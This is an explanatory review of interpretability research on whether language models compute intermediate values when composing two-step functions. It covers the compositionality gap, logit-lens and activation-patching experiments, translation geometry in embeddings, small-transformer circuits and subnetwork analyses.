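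A simple decoder identified the country from the activation at the prompt's last token with 92 to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing that whole activation had no effect through layer 20. The country could also be decoded at the city's name, and in those layers the model used it only there.

The same model gave different results on two-step arithmetic, where it had to work out b from two digits and then add it to or subtract it from a third number. When the model answered directly, a probe read b with up to 58% accuracy at the end of the prompt. Shalev Merin then replaced the activations in every layer at all five positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer. In pairs of problems with equal answers, at most 0.3% of cases gave the result expected if these activations carried b. Replacing the activations at one of the original digits gave that result in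 88 to 90% of cases.

The model therefore didn't carry b forward as a separate value. It may have combined all three numbers late, or looked up the answer for the whole combination. In pairs with different answers, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, so the model may weakly carry something else, such as b combined with the third number.

### The compositionality gap

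In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Khandelwal and Pavlick compared 18 two-step tasks, including finding a word's opposite and translating it, finding a film's director and then the director's birth year, and adding 100 to a number and then doubling it. Each prompt gave ten example inputs with their final answers, followed by a new input, without describing the steps.

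They first measured the compositionality gap, a term Ofir Press and colleagues introduced in 2022. Among the examples where a model gets every step right separately, the gap is the share where it gets the composition wrong. If a model gets both steps right in 80 examples but gives the right final answer in only 48 of them, the gap is 32/80, or 40%.

The gap ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task, for Llama 3 3B, a language model with three billion parameters. Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested a wider set of models on four of the tasks.

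| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the benefit diminished with size. Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so their smaller gaps don't show that they compose better internally. All these models are much less capable than the best current ones.

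Part of the gap comes from the prompts, which require a model to work out the combined function from ten examples. This may be harder than recognising either step. With added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it. A clear gap remained across the models as a whole.

### Two routes to the answer

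Khandelwal and Pavlick then used the logit lens to see how Llama 3 3B reached its correct answers. In each layer, they ranked all the tokens by how strongly the activations pointed to them, and recorded the reciprocal rank of the intermediate value, which is 1 if the value ranks first and 0.5 if it ranks second. They measured how strongly the model represented the intermediate value by its highest score in any layer. They also counted g(x) as an intermediate value where a task allowed that route, such as translating a word before finding its opposite.

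Twelve tasks had enough correct answers to analyse. When the task was to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the English opposite usually appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared without any visible trace of the director. Even two tasks with the same structure, "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double", left different traces.

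Most examples clearly belonged to one group or the other, with the measure either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of all examples. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the two mechanisms compositional and direct. Both can produce correct answers, and a task's accuracy was only weakly related to how often the intermediate value appeared (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

The logit lens may miss an intermediate value that the model has computed. Khandelwal and Pavlick represented each value by its first token, which for a director is often just a first name. The model could identify the director without making that name a likely output. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) also reported that middle layers can represent a whole set of possible intermediate answers, so a search for one value may understate what they represent. However, Khandelwal and Pavlick found similar patterns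 with a second decoding method, so the difference between tasks does not depend on the logit lens alone.

They also tested whether models used the decoded values, by moving an activation between tasks with the same first step but different second steps. Suppose one prompt asks for the opposite of "bogus" in Spanish and another asks for the opposite of "philosophical" in German. If the activation from the German prompt carries the opposite, "practical", moving it into the Spanish prompt should make the model favour "práctico", which is not the right answer to either prompt.

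The scores moved in the predicted direction. On average, the original answer's score fell by 0.95 and the predicted new answer's rose by 0.20. But the score of the other prompt's own answer, here the German "praktisch", rose by 0.24, so the activation carried more than the opposite. An activation that still contained the word "philosophical" could also have favoured "práctico". This is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses the intermediate value than Shalev Merin's test, which removed copies of the input. The effects were larger in examples where the lens had detected an intermediate value, as the two-mechanism account predicts.

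### How a translation can skip the middle step

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the mechanism a model used was related to its embeddings. If adding the same vector to every x takes it to g(f(x)), a network can answer without computing f(x).

Suppose the task is to go from a landmark to its country and then to that country's capital. In this made-up example, adding (2, 1) to the landmark's vector gives the capital's vector.

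| Landmark | Landmark's vector | After adding (2, 1) | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning Tower of Pisa | (3, −1) | (5, 0) | Rome |
| Neuschwanstein Castle | (2, 2) | (4, 3) | Berlin |
| Stonehenge | (−2, 4) | (0, 5) | London |

A transformer's layers add their outputs to a running vector, so once the examples have indicated the task, one layer could add (2, 1) without the model representing Italy or any other country as an intermediate step.

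The translation usually can't be exact. Pompeii is also in Italy, so an exact translation to Rome would require Pompeii and the Leaning Tower to have the same vector. But an approximate translation can be enough. If Pompeii's vector is (3, −2), adding (2, 1) gives (5, −1), which still matches Rome better than it matches Berlin or London.

For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick used 100 examples to fit the best translation from the input embeddings to the vectors the model uses to score its outputs. They then measured the cosine similarity between the translation's outputs and the correct answers on the remaining examples. The better the translation fitted a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate value, with an r² of 0.65 in Llama 3 3B. The relationship also appeared in four other models, with an average r² of 0.66. With the second decoding method, r² fell to 0.30 in Llama 3 3B.

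This doesn't show that the geometry causes the choice. The main correlation comes from only 12 tasks, which differ in many other ways. If the training text often mentions certain landmarks together with their capitals, training could store the direct association and align the vectors at the same time. The geometry would then result from memorising the combination. Cosine similarity can also be high for a task whose answers all have similar vectors, even if the translation barely distinguishes between them. A causal test would change the embeddings so that the translation no longer works, keep the facts the same, and check whether the intermediate value appears.

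### Is the direct route a shortcut?

A model that stores g∘f as a single function gives right answers without composing f and g, so it has learned a shortcut solution. This can be reasonable, just as it is reasonable for someone to remember that 12 × 12 is 144 instead of working it out. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the functions a model learns to represent well in training may serve as primitives, which it composes to compute other functions.

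However, a stored combination is harder to reuse. A model that links films directly to their directors' birth years would need separate links to answer questions about the directors' birthplaces. If later training corrected a director's birth year, the answers about that director's films might not change. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the compositional mechanism to generalise better, but they didn't test this.

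A network that never computes f(x) isn't necessarily using a shortcut. Suppose adding (1, 0) takes a landmark to its country and adding (1, 1) takes a country to its capital. A network could represent the two translations separately and add both at the same time. It would be combining two primitives, but no vector along the way would represent the country, so the logit lens would class the computation as direct. This resembles the parallel additions that were possible in the arithmetic experiment.

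### A circuit that separates positions from symbols

Researchers can trace a composition in more detail in a small network. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) studies a transformer with a two-layer encoder, which reads the whole input, and a two-layer decoder, which writes the answer one token at a time. Each input defines new symbols and functions, so the network can't memorise what they mean.

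For example, the input might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and give a single example of a function S, in which "B S D" becomes "pink blue pink". The network then has to work out "A S B". The output in the example gives the colours of the third, first and third tokens, in that order, so the answer is "blue red blue".

The circuit separates a symbol's position from its identity. Attention heads first link each colour in the example's output to the position of its letter, which gives the pattern third, first, third. Other heads link the colours to positions in the new question, so red becomes first and blue becomes third. For each position in the pattern, the decoder then selects the matching colour. A position such as "third", rather than the letter B, connects the two stages, so searching only for the letter could miss how the circuit works.

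Tang and colleagues found the heads by ablation, replacing a head's output with its average. They tested both removing a single head and keeping only a single head, because each test can miss heads that the other finds. Removing one head changes little when other heads supply the same information, and keeping only one is not enough when two heads supply different parts of it. The heads that link colours in the example to positions each supplied a different part. Keeping two of them was enough to preserve the position pattern, and removing either disrupted it.

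To test the explanation, the researchers swapped the position information for A and B where it entered one branch of the circuit. In the example, the head that selects the output should then select blue instead of red. Its attention shifted as predicted, while random shuffles had no systematic effect. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. The edit only partly controlled the answers, because other heads also contribute to the output, and removing any single head from the intact network made little difference.

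A second network, with three layers in each half, learned a similar circuit. But when the researchers wrote the function symbol first, as in "S A B", accuracy fell to chance. The network had learned to apply new functions to new symbols only in a fixed format. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gave the same account of the circuit but reported 98% test accuracy, compared with 94% in the later version.

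### Searching for separate subnetworks

Earlier studies looked for a separate part of the network for each operation but did not trace how the parts connect. In 2021, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication in a network trained on both. But on SCAN, subnetworks that handled one part of the data often failed on other parts, which suggested that the network did not reuse general operations.

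Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, extended this approach to image and language models. In one task, a network saw four images, three of which showed one shape inside another and touching it, and had to pick the fourth. After training the network, they searched for a subset of its weights that could detect "inside" but not "touching", then removed that subset. If the network handles the two properties separately, the removal should damage only its ability to detect "inside".

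Many networks showed this pattern, but not for every property. In some image networks, judgements about contact depended on a small separate subnetwork, while judgements about number depended on weights spread more widely. Three of the results were no stronger than in networks with random weights. This control matters because choosing weights can itself create a working solution that training never produced. Starting from pretrained weights made the separation more consistent in language models but not in image models.

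These tasks combine two properties of one image or sentence, and neither judgement needs the result of the other. So the study shows that networks can separate primitives, but not that they compute f(x) and pass it to g. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) adds some support from a sequential setting. It found that similar string operations have overlapping circuits, and it combined circuits to represent more complex operations.

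Kumon and Yanaka (2025) showed in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* that a subnetwork can perform well and still contain a shortcut. Their transformer translated English into Japanese. In training, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "the pen on the table", but in the test they described indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The whole network scored 47% on the test sentences, while one of its subnetworks scored 91%.

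The researchers then erased grammatical information from the subnetwork's activations. Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end cut accuracy almost to zero. Erasing only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects reduced accuracy much less, although a compositional solution should depend on that information. The subnetwork had learned part of its non-compositional method early and kept it while its use of grammar improved. The researchers had also used examples of the new sentence type to find the subnetwork, so its 91% accuracy does not show what the whole network could do unaided.

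### What happens in larger models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studied Anthropic's Claude models with a modified logit lens that first corrects for how later layers usually transform the activations. This correction makes earlier layers easier to read.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "spider" before answering 8. When the researchers swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Similar swaps gave the predicted answer in 54% of 50 two-step questions for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The vector for "spider" might already have contained some of the answer, so the researchers also swapped the answer itself. Swapping the intermediate value took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which is evidence that the model used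 the intermediate value before it had the answer.

These rates don't measure how often the models compose in general, because the researchers chose questions with a known intermediate concept and checked that the lens could find it. Their prompts also described the steps in words, which Khandelwal and Pavlick avoided in their main tests because it might encourage the compositional mechanism. The two studies therefore don't conflict, and a model may solve the same question differently depending on its wording.

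In much smaller models, a readable intermediate value may have no measurable effect on the answer. The forum post *small models have a global workspace* reports that the value was readable for 13 of the 22 two-step questions that two GPT-2 models answered correctly, but replacing it never produced the predicted answer. In a newer model with 1.7 billion parameters, replacing the value produced the predicted answer for 18 of the 37 questions the model answered correctly.

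Large models can fail at tasks that need only one intermediate step. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompts gave three people's birth years and said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. To find the birth year of someone in the second group, a model had to identify the matching person in the first group and then look up that person's birth year. The prompt contained every fact needed, but none of the models reliably beat guessing, which would be right a third of the time.
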